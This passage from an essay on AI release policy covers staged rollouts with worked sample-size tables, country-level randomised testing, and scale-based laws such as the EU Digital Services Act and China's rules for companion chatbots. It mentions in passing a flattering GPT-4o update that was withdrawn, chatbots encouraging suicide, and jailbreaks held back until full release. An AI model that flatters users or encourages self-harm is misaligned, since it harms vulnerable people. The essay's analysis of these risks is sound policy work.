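Under its safety framework, OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber separate risk ratings for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, but none for emotional dependence. Toh and Jain's scheme has a similar gap. Their tests of dangerous capabilities include persuasion, but a companion chatbot built on a small model with no tools could still land in the lowest tier, which allows anonymous use.

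OpenAI already makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers a higher risk for cyber misuse. It could similarly make ChatGPT less agreeable, or have it suggest a break sooner, when an account shows signs of mania. Users would keep the service without having to prove anything. But the company would be inferring mental illness from private conversations, and a false alarm could offend or frighten someone who was well. Making the model less agreeable for everyone is the better place to start because it avoids that inference.

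### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small group, looks for harm, and then decides whether to enlarge the group. Unlike country and age gates, this ties the number of users to what the company has learned.

The first group has to be large enough to reveal the problem. If a harmful behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the company needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 600,000 if reviewers recognise only half the cases. Reading 300,000 conversations at two minutes each would take a person 10,000 hours, so software has to do most of the reading.

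The company can then use the result to decide how many people to admit next. If it finds no cases in 300,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 1 in 100,000, by the rule of three. If the company will accept at most 100 cases a week at that rate, it can allow 10 million conversations in the second week, or 2 million users at five conversations each. The table continues the calculation up to a billion users.

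| Week | Users | Conversations | Highest plausible rate if reviewers find no case | Expected cases if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 million | 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 | 67 million | 333 million | 9 in 1 billion | 3,300 |
| 4 | 1 billion | 5 billion | Under 1 in 1 billion | 50,000 |

A harmless update would reach everyone in the fourth week. If the behaviour occurred once in 100,000 conversations, reviewers would probably notice it in the first week, after about three cases instead of 50,000. The limit of 100 is arbitrary, and a company might accept many more cases of mild flattery but no cases of encouraging suicide. If reviewers caught only half the cases, the same rule would add about a week.

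Real releases have been staged faster and for other reasons. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days". Those organisations were in the Daybreak programme, and their work could reveal a good deal about hacking but very little about how Astra talks to a lonely person. Anthropic staged Fable 5's inclusion in its subscription plans according to how much computing capacity it had.

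Even a short delay annoys people. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. More seriously, staging also delays improvements. If an update makes ChatGPT better at responding to suicidal users, as OpenAI claimed for GPT-5 in October 2025, every week of testing leaves most of those users with the worse version. The company could shorten the stages for an urgent fix, as long as it checks whether the fix has made something else worse.

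### Countries as test groups

A company can use a country gate to measure the effects of a new version by releasing it in a few countries and holding it back in others. This comparison suits effects that spread between people. If only some pupils in a school have a chatbot, the others may still use it on a friend's phone, but most people in a country without it will not use it. Countries also have hospital records and helpline figures, which can show changes that never appear in a chat log.

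Releasing a new version in one country is not enough to show its effects. If calls to a helpline rise in Portugal after a release there and stay level in Spain, the cause could be a strike or a heatwave. If the company instead picks three of six similar countries at random, there are 20 possible choices. Even if the new version had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three countries with it had the three worst results. With fewer than six countries, a simple ranking like this could not meet the usual 5% standard of evidence. Choosing accounts at random within each country gives a more precise comparison when effects do not spread between users.

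The results may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic says the quality of Claude's answers varies by language, so a model that handles a crisis well in English may do worse in Amharic. Companies might also be tempted to test first where regulators are weak. A country comparison would be useless for Grok's edited photographs, because the person pictured may live in a country without the feature.

Trials with small groups miss some problems, wherever the groups are. Early-access volunteers are often enthusiasts. Criminals have little reason to reveal a jailbreak during a trial if they can save it for the full release. A month-long trial cannot show what a year of daily conversation does to someone. Companies therefore need to keep monitoring after the last stage and be ready to withdraw a version, as OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. Anthropic once suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos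 5 and later restored it, which it could do only because it had never handed out copies of the models.

### Laws that depend on scale

The EU's Digital Services Act already bases some duties on a service's size. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. These services must assess the risks they create at least once a year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act lists serious harm to users' mental wellbeing among these risks, so the duty could cover a model that flatters users more, as well as an image editor.

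That second duty is close to a gate on new behaviour, but it works only if the company carries it out and the Commission checks. X was subject to it when Grok's edit button appeared, but X had not mentioned Grok in any of its published risk reports.

The Act does not fit ChatGPT well, because lawmakers wrote it for services that host or search other people's material. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. That is well above the threshold, but the duties apply only after the Commission designates a service, and it had not designated ChatGPT when OpenAI published the figure.

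China has rules specifically for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional ties with users. They took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required a security assessment when a company launched such a service, made major technical changes to it, or reached 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over when a user expressed suicidal intent, and these protections would have covered adults too.

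The draft's lower threshold would catch problems much earlier. A behaviour that harms one user in 100,000 each month would harm about one person a month in a service of 100,000 users, and about 450 in a service of 45 million. But a small company would have to pay for an assessment before it has much income. In China, the regulator that receives the assessment also enforces political censorship, so a safety review gives it another way to control what a chatbot may discuss.

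User numbers are only a rough guide to harm. An app that 50,000 isolated people talk to for hours may do more harm than a translation tool with 50 million users. A threshold based on total hours of conversation would come closer to measuring exposure.

In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan on November 30, 2026, that goes further than an assessment. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block a release whose risks they judged unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The plan mainly addresses dangers such as theft of the model and loss of control over it. A single decision before release would miss rare and slow harms that appear only in use. To catch these, a law could require a company to show its results at each increase in users, with stricter evidence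 for a companion chatbot than for a spelling checker.
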